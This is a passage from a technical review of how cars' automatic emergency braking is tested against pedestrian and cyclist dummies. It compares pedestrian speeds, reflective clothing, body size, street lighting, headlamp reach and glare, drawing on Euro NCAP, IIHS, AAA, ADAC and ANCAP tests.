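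Requiring equal impact speeds would therefore penalise this car for the layout of the street, and could reward a worse car that hit both children at 26 km/h. Testers can avoid both mistakes by calculating the best achievable result at each target speed and judging the car against that. They should also state the delay and braking strength they assumed, because both strongly affect the result.

### Starting closer to the road

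Euro NCAP has a related variation that keeps the target's speed the same but cuts its distance from the impact point by 25%. In the nearside pedestrian test, the dummy starts 3.0 metres from the car's centreline instead of 4.0. At 5 km/h, it moves for 2.6 seconds instead of 3.3 before an impact at 25% of the car's width. As with faster targets, the car only has to avoid a red result.

The shorter start gives the car less time to observe the walker, but the walker is still 0.6 metres outside the car's path at the last moment when the car can brake in time. This helps testers interpret a failure with the 8 km/h walker. If the car also fails with the shorter start, it probably needs more time to detect and track a pedestrian. If it passes, the more likely problem is that it waits for pedestrians to come close before it brakes.

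The comparison is imperfect for pedestrians because the 8 km/h dummy moves for only 2.3 seconds. A 5 km/h dummy would have to start 2.6 metres from the centreline to move for the same time. Testers could instead start the 8 km/h dummy 6.2 metres away, which would restore the original 3.3 seconds of movement and change only the distance at which the car must commit.

For the nearside cyclist, increasing the speed and shortening the ride can reduce the time by the same amount. The dummy normally rides the last 17 metres to the middle of the car at a steady 15 km/h, which takes 4.1 seconds. Raising the speed to 20 km/h cuts this to 3.1 seconds. Shortening the distance by a quarter does the same, if the testers apply that reduction to the 17 metres. In that case, a car that passes with the shorter ride but fails with the faster one had the same time to detect and track both cyclists.

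The shorter start changes much less with the hidden child. The child still reaches full speed at about the point where it emerges from behind the parked cars, so a camera records nearly the same movement.

### How fast pedestrians actually cross

Petersson and colleagues compared reconstructed German crashes with measurements from roadside sensors at two crossings, one in Norway and one in Stockholm:

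| Source | Mean pedestrian speed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 321 German crashes, pedestrian from the right, two seconds before impact | 7.0 km/h | 4.4 km/h |
| 150 German crashes, pedestrian from the left, two seconds before impact | 7.1 km/h | 5.4 km/h |
| Norwegian crossing, middle of the road | 5.7 km/h | 1.9 km/h |
| Stockholm crossing, middle of the road | 5.3 km/h | 1.2 km/h |

The standard pedestrian speed of 5 km/h is typical of people at a marked crossing. In Stockholm, 90% of pedestrians crossed at 4.5 to 6.5 km/h, and some ran across in front of a car at up to 8 km/h. By these measurements, the variants at 3 and 8 km/h are unusual.

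In the crash data, 8 km/h is only slightly above the mean pedestrian speed, and the large standard deviations suggest a mixture of people walking and running. One standard deviation above the mean for pedestrians from the right (the nearside in Germany) is about 11 km/h. Euro NCAP uses that speed for its faster farside adult, but its nearside adult never exceeds 8 km/h. A nearside runner at 11 km/h would still be 1.9 metres outside the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h when the car had to begin full braking.

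Faster pedestrians may be more common in crashes because they give drivers less time to react. The locations also differ, since most of the German straight-crossing crashes happened away from marked crossings. The exact difference between pedestrian speeds in crashes and in ordinary walking is uncertain, because reconstructed speeds are estimates and two crossings cannot represent all ordinary walking. Even so, ordinary crossings are a poor guide to the range of pedestrian speeds to test, just as ordinary traffic is a poor guide to the range of car speeds.

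### What track tests have found

Track tests have so far provided little public evidence about the effect of target speed alone. The VERDAS project tested three AEB systems already on the market in standard crossing scenarios and in the variants it proposed. Petersson and colleagues leave the results out of their paper and refer to the project's final report for examples. In a summary published by Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance (VERDAS)*, the project's members state that properties of the environment had the greatest effect in the pedestrian scenarios, but they give no figures and no separate result for speed.

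That fits Euro NCAP's four-car trials, in which clutter could also do more harm than a wider range of speeds. But Petersson and Ryrberg helped write both papers, so the findings may not be independent. For cyclists, Vinnova's *VErification methods for Robust Driver Assist System performance 2 (VERDAS 2)* describes new scenarios for the 2026 and 2029 ratings, again without test results.

The remaining evidence does not isolate the effect of the pedestrian's speed. The running child in Grover and colleagues' trials was also hidden, and the simulated searches on Autoware Mini, an ADS, varied the pedestrian's speed together with other properties.

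Laboratories may already have the data to tell whether a car brakes based on a pedestrian's predicted path or only on distance, even in runs where it avoids the dummy. Euro NCAP requires them to record the target's position and speed at least 100 times a second, along with the moment AEB activates. A car that predicts the pedestrian's path well should begin braking at about the same TTC for pedestrians walking at 3, 5 and 8 km/h. A car that waits until each pedestrian is 0.6 metres from the car's path would begin braking at TTCs of about 1.3, 0.8 and 0.5 seconds respectively.

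## Changing clothing, body size and type of road user

Unlike a change of speed, a change of clothes or shape does not affect the dummy's timing or movement, so a worse result most likely comes from the sensors or the software that classifies what they detect. All the track tests in this section involve AEB in ordinary cars, not an ADS.

### What each sensor responds to

A pedestrian stands out to a camera by being lighter or darker than whatever is behind. The usual measure of this contrast is

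*C* = (*T* − *B*) / *B*,

where *T* is the luminance of the target (roughly, how bright it looks to the camera) and *B* is the luminance of the background. Zero means that the two are equally bright, and a negative value means that the target is darker. If the same light falls on two matt surfaces, the share of light each one reflects can stand in for its luminance. Suppose a dark coat reflects 5%, a pale jacket 60%, asphalt 10% and fresh snow 80%:

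| | Against asphalt | Against snow |
|---|---|---|
| Dark coat | −0.50 | −0.94 |
| Pale jacket | +5.00 | −0.25 |

Of the two jackets, the pale one is much easier to see against asphalt but harder to see against snow. These figures don't apply at night when headlamps light the pedestrian but not the background.

Smajić (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, trained six widely used image detectors on computer-generated street scenes, and five of them also on photographs of German streets. These were research programs, not parts of any AEB system or ADS. Contrast between pedestrian and background had no clear effect on how many pedestrians they found, but the share found dropped by 50% where the pedestrian's outline was least sharp.

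One possible reason is that average contrast can hide strong contrast at the edges. For example, a person might wear a white top that reflects 60% of the light and black trousers, covering an equal area, that reflect 4%. Against a wall that reflects 32%, the person's average contrast is zero. But the top is almost 90% brighter than the wall and the trousers almost 90% darker, so the whole outline is sharp.

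Lidar uses near-infrared light. Many black dyes absorb visible light but let near infrared through to the fibres, which scatter it back. A black coat coloured with such a dye can therefore give a strong lidar echo, while one coloured with carbon pigment looks the same but gives a weak echo. If the fabric fills the beam, the maximum detection range is proportional to the square root of the fabric's reflectance. A lidar with a maximum range of 200 metres for fabric that reflects 80% of the light would have a maximum range of 50 metres for fabric that reflects 5%. That is still more than four times the braking distance from 50 km/h, so dark fabric should matter to lidar mainly at higher speeds.

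Ordinary clothing is nearly transparent to car radar, and most of the echo comes from the body underneath, so size and metal matter more than colour. The maximum detection range grows only with the fourth root of the echo's strength, so a child whose echo is half as strong as an adult's can still be detected at 84% of the distance. Parked cars cause a bigger difficulty, because their far stronger echo can mask a child standing next to them. The metal in a bicycle frame or pushchair usually makes the person easier for radar to detect, but not necessarily easier to classify.

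### Why conspicuous clothing can fail

Reflective clothing makes pedestrians much easier for human drivers to see. Dagens PS's *Livsfara* quotes figures from the Swedish insurer Folksam showing that a driver using low beams can see a pedestrian with a good reflector from up to 125 metres away, compared with 20 to 30 metres for a pedestrian in dark clothes without one. At 50 km/h, the reflector gives the driver nine seconds before reaching the pedestrian, instead of about two.

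High-visibility workwear combines fluorescent fabric with retroreflective strips. The fabric converts ultraviolet and blue light into yellow or orange, which makes it unusually bright by day but adds little under headlamps. The strips send light back towards its source, so they mainly help in the dark, when headlamps shine on them. When the strips are on the wrists, knees and ankles, drivers see a pattern of moving points and quickly recognise somebody walking.

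A detector that classifies each image separately cannot use that movement. It responds to the patterns that distinguished people in its training images, so reflective strips may not help if few of those people wore them. Brighter pedestrians are also not always easier to detect. In Smajić's computer-generated scenes, the detectors found over 30% fewer of the brightest pedestrians, though this effect did not appear in the photographs.

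The strips can also spoil the image. Suppose a strip is 500 times as bright as the black cloth around it when viewed from the camera's position, and the image has 256 levels of brightness. If the exposure keeps the strip just below the maximum, the cloth comes out at level 0 or 1, too dark to distinguish from the night background. A longer exposure shows the cloth but saturates the strip, and glare spreads into neighbouring pixels. Cameras in cars reduce this problem by combining long and short exposures. Even so, the clearest thing in the image may be a set of separate bright bars rather than the continuous body the software needs.

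### Black, white and reflective clothing at night

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, tested three 2023 car models with an adult dummy in different clothing (Kidd and Spivey, 2025, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*). Each car approached at 40 km/h while the dummy crossed from the nearside or the farside, with an impact location of 25%. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips three centimetres wide on the limbs and joints.

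The researchers combined every outfit with three levels of street lighting: none, 10 lux and 20 lux, the level US guidance recommends for crossings. The cars used low beams, except in some extra runs that used high beams with the dummy in black. The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2% (one run).

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed before impact. With low beams, the Honda and the Mazda slowed by:

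| Car and street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Neither car slowed at all for the dummy with strips, although both slowed at least sometimes for the same dummy in plain black. On an unlit road, the Mazda slowed more for the reflective jacket than for black clothes, so bright reflections alone cannot explain why it did not react to the strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have detected the strips as a segmented form and not as a complete person. This would fit the Mazda's response to the jacket, which makes one large bright patch. The Honda did not react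 to the jacket either and may have a different problem.

White clothing produced some odd results. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for the dummy in black but only 32% for the dummy in white, which a human driver would find easier to see. The Honda did not slow for white on an unlit road but nearly stopped for it at 10 lux. Because the effect of clothing depended on the light, testers who compared black with white only on the unlit road would have concluded that white clothing made no difference to the Honda.

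Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Each average comes from only about four runs, pooled from the two crossing directions, and Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests. One or two bad runs could explain why the Honda slowed less for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10 lux. The result for the strips is much firmer, because each car failed to react in about a dozen runs, covering both directions and all three light levels.

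The standard IIHS dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. The Honda had earned an "advanced" grade in an earlier IIHS night-time rating that used dummies dressed this way, and a buyer could not have learned from that grade about a problem with reflective clothing.

Both manufacturers replied to the findings in Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025), but neither reply explained the failures. Mazda said its engineers were already using the results, with special attention to pedestrians at night. Honda called the tests "non-standard" and promised to analyse them to help improve future models.

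### Later tests with real workwear

The IIHS dummy wore its reflective strips on black cloth, but road workers wear theirs on fluorescent orange or yellow. Kidd and Spivey left open whether the brighter cloth would preserve the human outline. Two motoring organisations have since tested real workwear and found that it does not solve the problem for many cars.

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) covers four cars and a dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective strips, made to the American Class 3 standard. The cars drove at 40 km/h and the dummy crossed at 5 km/h. By day, the workwear did not make any of the four cars perform worse. At night, with low beams and no street lighting, its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The Honda and the Toyota avoided the dummy in the following numbers of runs:

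| Car | Standard clothes, day | Workwear, day | Standard clothes, night | Workwear, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

By day, the Honda began braking at a TTC of 1.01 to 1.06 seconds whatever the dummy wore. At night, it braked in three of the five runs with standard clothes (once too late to avoid contact) and in none with workwear. If clothing had no effect, all three reactions would still fall in the standard group about one time in twelve, so this result is weak by itself, but the IIHS result for another Honda makes it more convincing. The difference between day and night also suggests that headlamp light on the strips caused the problem, rather than the fluorescent colour. The Toyota began braking at a TTC of 1.15 to 1.38 seconds in all 20 runs.

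ADAC, the German motoring club, tested six more cars at night in 2026. dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung* reports that all six braked in time for an adult dummy in an ordinary warning vest, but almost all reacted too late or not at all when the adult wore standard workwear. All six also detected a child in dark clothes, but nearly every system failed when the child wore reflective clothing.

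ADAC's experts suspect that reflective strips close to the ground confuse the systems. Work trousers and some children's clothes have such strips, but vests do not. The experts blame the classification software more than the sensors. Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* adds that the problem affected both cars with only a camera and cars that combined camera and radar. This makes a fault in one type of sensor a less likely explanation, but ADAC did not establish the cause in any particular car. Only the Mercedes CLA coped with the child in reflective clothing, and it still sometimes warned late or failed to avoid the adult in workwear.

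According to Fakti.bg's *ADAC*, the testers first found a speed at which each car could still avoid a dummy without warning clothing, then used that speed for the other outfits. If a car is near its limit at that speed, a slight delay is enough to cause a collision, so the failures range from cars that braked a little late to cars that never braked. The six cars also can't be ranked against each other, because they were tested at different speeds. The child dummy with reflective material also carried a school bag, which changes its outline, so the material may not fully explain the failures with that dummy.

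Kidd and ADAC both advise people to keep wearing reflective clothing because it helps human drivers far more than it hinders AEB. Dagens PS cites a Finnish review of 23 pedestrians who died in darkness or twilight without reflectors. Investigators judged that a reflector would probably have prevented nine of the deaths. But an ADS has no driver to notice a reflector from 125 metres away, so detecting people in reflective clothing matters even more for an ADS than for AEB.

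### Hats, bags, umbrellas and snow

Canadian engineers tried a wider range of everyday appearances in more than 1,000 track tests of 13 cars from model years 2019 to 2021. They kept the dummy's speed and path the same. For each car, they found the highest speed at which it reliably avoided the standard dummy by day, then usually repeated the test five times at that speed with a new outfit or accessory. They also recorded when the car warned the driver, as an indication of when it had detected the dummy.

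Jacket colour had no consistent effect in daylight. When the adult dummy wore a hat with a light or dark jacket, two cars did as well as before or better, and two did worse. Adding an umbrella made all five cars tested hit the dummy more often. When the child dummy wore a hat, a blue jacket and a backpack, four of five cars warned later, and the fifth avoided only one collision in six runs. The engineers concluded that the silhouette mattered more than the colour, which fits Smajić's result for outlines.

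When the adult had the umbrella, two of the five cars warned earlier but hit the adult more often. A mistaken warning does much less harm than mistaken emergency braking, so a system may warn on evidence too weak to trigger the brakes. Testers who record only the warning could therefore miss a loss of performance.

Contrast does not fully explain the results of the snow tests. A dark-clothed dummy contrasts more with snow than with asphalt, yet four of five cars hit the adult dummy more often when the background was snow, and three of four hit the child dummy more often. The engineers had prepared the track for good braking, so poor grip was not the cause. The bright snow may have made the camera shorten its exposure and lose detail in the clothing, or the software may have had little training on snowy scenes.

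Each of the 13 cars took part in only some of these tests, so the results are more reliable for identifying which accessories deserve further attention than for estimating how often they cause failures. The results don't conflict with those from IIHS, because light and dark jackets can both leave a usable outline in daylight, while a dark one may leave almost none under low beams.

### Children, cyclists and scooters

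A smaller person covers fewer pixels. A child 1.2 metres tall at a distance of 20 metres is as tall in the image as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres. The detectors in Smajić's study found fewer pedestrians at very small image heights, so a child's size can delay detection. A car travelling at 50 km/h can start braking as late as about 11 metres from the child, and at that distance the child is large enough in the image that size alone should seldom matter. Size matters more at higher speeds, or when the car has to predict the child's path well in advance.

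Euro NCAP's crossing tests do not isolate the effect of body size, because only the child dummy starts behind parked cars. Testers could measure this effect by using the child dummy in the nearside adult test, with the same speed, starting point and impact location and no parked cars.

Unusual proportions can make even large targets harder to detect. The standard adult dummy is about 1.8 metres tall and half a metre wide, so its width is 28% of its height. Adding an umbrella one metre across that raises the total height to two metres increases this to 50%. A cyclist seen from the side is about as wide as tall, and people who are bending down or using a wheelchair also have proportions unlike the dummy's. Smajić's detectors missed more of the people whose images had an unusual ratio of width to height. Nearly all the training examples had similar proportions, so the problem may be partly a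 shortage of examples with other proportions, which manufacturers can correct.

The type of road user affects prediction as well as detection. Software that classifies a cyclist correctly can predict a speed of 15 or 20 km/h and few sudden stops. But a cyclist's outline resembles a pedestrian's from directly in front or behind, and software that confuses the two may predict the wrong movement.

The rider of a standing scooter has the upright shape of a pedestrian but can move as fast as a cyclist. In the Canadian tests, two cars warned at least as early for a dummy on a scooter as for the standard dummy, and avoided it at least as often. The scooter did not impair detection, but it moved at the standard pedestrian speed, so the tests do not show whether the cars would have coped with one at 20 km/h. Testers could check this by running the scooter at both speeds and adding a cyclist at 20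 km/h. If a car avoids the slow scooter and the cyclist but hits the fast scooter, its software may be treating the rider as a pedestrian.

### Comparing age groups and skin tones

Some researchers have tested whether detectors miss certain groups of people more often than others. Early studies compared age groups and genders, and *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) also examines pose and people partly hidden by other objects. Researchers usually run a detector on street photographs, label the people in them by group and compare the share of each group that the detector misses. This is cheaper than a track test and covers far more people, but the groups in the photographs may also differ in distance, lighting or surroundings.

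Suppose a detector finds 95% of people who are tall in the image and 70% of people who are short in it, whatever their age. If 80% of the adults and 50% of the children are tall in the image, the detector finds 90% of adults and 82.5% of children. The gap disappears when researchers compare only adults and children of equal image height. That comparison would help an engineer decide whether the software needs more training pictures of children, but it removes the effect of children's smaller size, which is the reason the detector misses them more often. To assess the danger to children, researchers should compare them with adults at the same distance, without adjusting for height.

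Skin tone is harder to study in photographs. Clothing covers most of the body, and a distant face may be only a few pixels wide, so researchers can label skin tone reliably only for people who are close and well lit. Detectors are least likely to miss these people, so a study may find no difference between skin tones because it used only clear pictures. Shade can also make skin look darker and the person harder to detect, so any difference a study does find may partly reflect the lighting.

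A track test avoids these problems, because testers can change the colour of the dummy's face and hands while keeping everything else the same. They should include bare arms and legs, which expose much more skin, and repeat the comparison at night. The IIHS and AAA tests did not include such a variant.

### How well a dummy represents a person

The adult dummy in the AAA tests represents a man of average build, and the platform under its feet adds about eight centimetres to its height. Changing its clothes does not show how a car would react to a short woman, a very large man or someone with a stoop. The dummy also does not reflect radar exactly as a human body does, and its echo was unexpectedly strong in the early European trials with a Mercedes.

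These flaws affect comparisons between outfits less than they affect absolute results. If the car reacts to a dummy in black clothes but not to the same dummy in reflective strips, the dummy's radar echo and body shape are unlikely to be the cause, because they hardly changed. The comparison is less reliable when the software barely recognises the dummy, because a small change in clothing could then make the software miss it, even though a real person in the same clothes would still be detectable.

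Dummy specifications aim to make dummies resemble people to the sensors, but Kidd and Spivey also warn that a fixed appearance may encourage manufacturers to design their software narrowly around it. They recommend that testing organisations vary the clothing. Euro NCAP does not do this in its standard track tests, though it accepts manufacturers' own data on appearance. An inexpensive way to test detection would be to drive past real people standing safely behind a barrier in the same outfits as the dummy, and log whether the system classifies each of them as a pedestrian.

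Crash records are not enough to determine how clothing affects these systems, but they support the broader finding that the systems perform poorly at night. IIHS research found that pedestrian AEB cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads, so the poor night-time results with dummies are unlikely to be due only to the dummies.

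## Changing the light

Day and night tests differ in several ways at once. After sunset, less light falls on the road, and most of it comes from street lamps instead of the whole sky. Oncoming headlamps can dazzle the camera, and the test vehicle switches on its own headlamps. A car may handle some of these changes but not others, and a result labelled only "day" or "night" doesn't show which, so testers need to vary them separately.

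Illuminance varies far more than any other property in these tests. Typical values on the road are:

| Condition | Illuminance |
|---|---|
| High sun, clear sky | 50,000–100,000 lux |
| Overcast day | 1,000–20,000 lux |
| Main street with lamps | 10–20 lux |
| Side street with few lamps | 1–5 lux |
| Unlit road, full moon | 0.1–0.3 lux |
| Unlit road, no moon | below 0.01 lux |

The direction of the light determines which side of the pedestrian is bright. A street lamp between the car and the pedestrian brightens the side facing the camera, while a lamp beyond the pedestrian leaves that side dark and produces a silhouette. A light meter lying on the road can give the same reading in both cases.

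Glare comes from a bright source in or near the camera's view. Some of its light scatters in the lens and windscreen, adding a haze that can reduce contrast even when there is plenty of light. Unlike other lights, the car's own headlamps move with the car, so the pedestrian gets brighter as it approaches.

### What happens in a camera

A camera compensates for falling light mainly with a longer exposure. For example, it might use 1 millisecond in daylight of 20,000 lux and 30 milliseconds on a street at 20 lux. The longer exposure is close to the limit for a camera taking 30 pictures a second. It is 30 times as long as the daytime exposure, but the street has a thousandth of the light, so each pixel collects about 1/33 of the light it collects by day.

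Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. A pixel that counts *N* photons on average therefore varies by about √*N* from one picture to the next. For a pixel that shows asphalt, the numbers might be:

| Scene | Exposure | Photons counted | Random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, 20,000 lux | 1 ms | 10,000 | 1% |
| Lit street, 20 lux | 30 ms | 300 | 6% |
| Dark road, 1 lux | 30 ms | 15 | 26% |

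A dark coat that reflects half as much light as the asphalt gives counts of 5,000, 150 and 7 or 8. On the dark road, the difference between coat and asphalt is less than twice the random variation, so one pixel isn't enough to tell them apart reliably. Software can average neighbouring pixels, which works for a large, close pedestrian but erases small details such as an arm. Real cameras also add electronic noise.

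The longer exposure at night causes more blur. A foot that swings at 3 metres per second moves 3 millimetres during the daytime exposure and 9 centimetres during the night one. When the car turns, the whole picture blurs. In Euro NCAP's 20 km/h turn, which has a radius of 14.75 metres, the image of a pedestrian 10 metres away shifts by the equivalent of about 11 centimetres during the 30-millisecond night exposure. The standard turning tests with pedestrians take place only by day, so they don't include this much blur.

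### Sensors that do not need daylight

Radar and lidar work in complete darkness because they measure the echoes of their own signals. Lidar may work slightly better at night, since sunlight contains near infrared that its receiver picks up as noise. But radar alone often cannot identify an object as a pedestrian, and AEB software may wait for the camera to confirm this before it brakes hard. A car with both radar and a camera can therefore still depend on the light. An ADS with lidar should depend on it less, because lidar measures the shape of the body as well as its distance.

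Thermal cameras detect the long-wave infrared that warm objects give off. They need no light, headlamps do not dazzle them, and a person stands out well on a cold night. They do less well on a warm evening, when the road may be about as warm as the pedestrian's clothes. A thick coat also hides much of the body's heat. Thermal cameras have fewer pixels than ordinary cameras, and manufacturers have to mount them outside the windscreen because a normal windscreen blocks this infrared.

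Standard dummies are a poor test of thermal cameras. An unheated dummy is roughly at air temperature, so a car that relied on thermal imaging could miss it but still detect a real person. *AEB / LSS Vulnerable Road User Systems*, the 2023 to 2025 test protocol from the Australasian rating programme ANCAP, lists radar, lidar, ordinary cameras and ultrasonic sensors as the sensors its targets suit.

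### How far headlamps reach

The illuminance from a headlamp falls with the square of the distance:

*E* = *I* / *d*²,

where *I* is the lamp's intensity in candela in the pedestrian's direction and *d* is the distance in metres. Suppose a car's two low beams together send 10,000 candela towards a pedestrian's legs, and its high beams 40,000:

| Distance | Time away at 50 km/h | Low beam | High beam |
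|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 5.8 s | 1.6 lux | 6.3 lux |
| 40 m | 2.9 s | 6.3 lux | 25 lux |
| 20 m | 1.4 s | 25 lux | 100 lux |
| 10 m | 0.7 s | 100 lux | 400 lux |

What reaches the camera also depends on how much light the clothing reflects. If the software needs the illuminance multiplied by the reflectance *r* to reach some minimum *k*, it can detect the pedestrian from

*d* = √(*rI* / *k*).

With *k* set to 0.6 lux, an arbitrary but convenient value, a pale garment that reflects 60% of the light is detectable under low beams from 100 metres, and a dark one that reflects 5% is detectable from 29 metres. High beams double both distances.

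A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 29 metres in 2.1 seconds. Full braking at 9 m/s² takes 10.7 metres, which leaves 1.3 seconds to classify the pedestrian, predict a path and decide. At 80 km/h, braking takes 27.4 metres and leaves less than a tenth of a second. An ADS can choose a speed that allows for this, but AEB has to work from whatever speed the driver has chosen. If an ADS needs one second before full braking, it can stop within 29 metres from up to about 56 km/h.

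The upper body gets much less light, because low beams have a sharp upper edge, the cut-off, that protects oncoming drivers. If the lamps are 65 centimetres above the road and the cut-off slopes down by 1%, its height is 45 centimetres at 20 metres and 25 centimetres at 40 metres, so only the pedestrian's lower legs are in the bright part of the beam. With 500 candela above the cut-off, a dark coat would become detectable from about 6 metres, too late to stop from 50 km/h. Many low beams reach higher on the nearside, so a pedestrian from the farside may stay in the dark for longer. Testers assessing headlamps should therefore send the dummy from both sides.

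### Setting up a repeatable night test

Street lighting is unlikely to be the same at different test tracks, so laboratories put up their own lamps. ANCAP bases its lit-street condition on an analysis of German crash data and European lighting standards for main urban roads. Its example layout has LED lamps 5 metres high and 25 metres apart. When the pedestrian comes from the nearside, three lamps stand before the pedestrian's path and two beyond it, four metres to the side of the car's path. When the pedestrian comes from the farside, the laboratory switches on two more lamps on that side.

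The laboratory then measures the light at set points on the ground, with the car's own lamps off:

| Measurement | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Background at the collision point, street lamps off | Below 1 lux |
| Average of 11 points on the car's path, nearside tests | 16–22 lux |
| Average of 11 points on the car's path, farside test | 20–30 lux |
| Each point on the pedestrian's path | Above 5 lux |

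The laboratory takes these readings before and after a complete series of tests. The lamps must not tilt towards the car's path, because they could dazzle the camera. Their light must be constant and a fairly neutral white.

The requirements set tight limits on illumination along the car's path but only a minimum along the pedestrian's path, so two laboratories could in principle meet them with 6 and 15 lux at the same point on the pedestrian's path. The farside test is also brighter than the nearside test, so testers who compare the two at night change the light as well as the pedestrian's direction and speed.

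A reading on the ground doesn't fully describe the light on an upright body either. The nearest lamps stand 12.5 metres before and beyond the pedestrian's path. Near the ground, the lamp before the path puts two and a half times as much light on an upright surface facing the car as on the road, while the lamp beyond the path puts none on that surface. If a laboratory switched off the lamp before the path and doubled the output of the one beyond it, a meter on the ground at the path would show almost no change, but the camera would record the pedestrian as a silhouette. Laboratories could detect such differences by also holding the meter upright, facing the approaching car, at knee and chest height.

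Headlamp settings depend on the scenario. ANCAP specifies low beams and street lamps for crossing pedestrians, and high beams without street lamps for pedestrians walking along the road ahead of the car. Euro NCAP also switches the street lamps off for pedestrians walking along the road, but since 2026 it has allowed high beams in this test only if the car has automatic high beams as standard. Other cars must use low beams, so the result depends on the lighting equipment as well as the sensors and software.

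Euro NCAP has a darkness condition of 1 lux, several times brighter than a full moon, for scenarios that it normally runs only by day, including every cyclist test. The target must carry realistic lights. The car passes if its result is any colour except red. Manufacturers support their claims mainly with data from real driving, though Euro NCAP can ask for a track test. A cyclist's lamp helps the camera detect that something is there but may reveal little of the cyclist's outline, so testers should also run an unlit bicycle as a separate variant.

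### Glare from headlamps and the sun

To test the effect of headlamp glare, Euro NCAP parks a car in the middle of the next lane, facing the test vehicle, with its low beams on and its front 1.5 to 2.5 metres beyond the pedestrian's path. The street lamps stay on. This setup is easy to repeat because the glare source and its distance from the pedestrian's path are the same in every run.

The difficulty the same headlamps create depends on which side the pedestrian comes from. A pedestrian from the nearside never passes in front of them, so the main problem is the veil of scattered light. A pedestrian from the farside crosses between the headlamps and the approaching camera and appears as a silhouette. If the lamps are 1.4 metres apart and the test car travels at 50 km/h, a pedestrian moving at 8 km/h passes one lamp about 1.7 seconds before impact and the other about 1.1 seconds before. Full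 braking has to begin 0.77 seconds before impact, so the silhouette appears shortly before then, when the software has to track the pedestrian steadily.

This variant also adds a stationary car to the scene, which could confuse the software even without glare from its headlamps. Testers can separate the two effects by repeating the run with the headlamps off. If the test vehicle fails in both runs, the glare is probably not the main problem.

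Low sun is much harder to repeat. At 50 degrees north in spring or autumn, the setting sun takes about half an hour to sink from 10 to 5 degrees above the horizon, and it moves about 6 degrees sideways in that time. If each run takes five minutes, testers get six runs, each with the sun in a different place. A straight track faces the low sun only at certain times of year, and thin cloud or dust on the windscreen can change the glare between runs. A lamp on the track cannot easily replace the sun, because the lamp's direction and brightness change as the car drives towards it.

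For these reasons, the standard daytime tests exclude driving towards direct sun. An early draft that Palao and colleagues reproduce lists low sun and oncoming headlamps as alternatives for many scenarios. The final protocol assigns sun glare to daytime scenarios and headlamp glare to night ones. For sun glare, manufacturers submit their own driving data and have to show only that the system remains available. This is weaker evidence than a measured impact speed, because an available system can still detect pedestrians a second too late.

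### Experiments that change only the light

Euro NCAP's crossing-pedestrian tests cover the same car speeds, pedestrian speeds and impact locations by day and night. For each scenario, laboratories drive only three randomly chosen combinations from the standard range and two from the extended range, so a car's day and night runs may differ in speed or impact location as well as light. To isolate the effect of light, testers have to repeat the same combination in both conditions.

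AAA compared day and night in its 2025 AEB tests. The Honda avoided the dummy in standard clothes in all five daytime runs but in only two of five at night. If light made no difference, all three failures would still fall at night about one time in twelve, so this one comparison is only suggestive. It also changed the illuminance, the direction of the light and the use of headlamps together, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

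The IIHS tests separated these changes better, because the low beams stayed on while the street lighting rose from none to 10 and then 20 lux. With the dummy in black, the Mazda reacted almost identically with no street lighting and at 10 lux, but far more strongly at 20 lux. Testers comparing only the two lower levels would have concluded that street lighting made no difference to the Mazda, so two light levels are too few to show how a system responds to light.

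Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, varied light and weather much more systematically, but they tested detection of a stop sign, not a pedestrian or cyclist. The team, from the US standards institute NIST, simulated a car approaching the sign at 48 km/h and ran five general-purpose image detectors on the camera pictures. They combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun compass direction with four degrees of obstruction, which made 972 scenarios. Each fog level appeared in 324 scenarios and each combination of fog and sun height in 108, so the results for fog do not depend on one particular setting of the other conditions.

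A detector met the criterion if its average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was within 25.55 metres of the sign, the car's stopping distance on a dry road. Poor light from fog and low sun had the greatest effect. The confidence of one detector, YOLOv8, varied most in the thickest fog with the sun at its lowest setting, which was 10 degrees below the horizon, so this result concerns darkness and not glare. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction. Detection also got worse in difficult conditions in a small number of runs with a real vehicle.

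The study gives a good reason to test fog and darkness together, but it doesn't estimate how often a car would miss a pedestrian, because it tested stop signs, which stand still and have a fixed shape and colour. Averaging the five detectors' confidence can also mislead. If four detectors find the sign with 90% confidence and the fifth finds nothing, the average is 72%, which is below the threshold. The researchers also treated disagreement between detectors as a warning of trouble, but this doesn't catch cases where all five miss an object. Their comparison of detection distance with stopping distance is more useful, and testers could apply it directly to pedestrians.

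### Why light and clothing interact

In even daylight, contrast depends only on how much light the pedestrian and the background reflect. Headlamps, however, give more light to whatever is closer, and the contrast becomes

*C* = (*r*ₜ*E*ₜ − *r*ᵦ*E*ᵦ) / *r*ᵦ*E*ᵦ,

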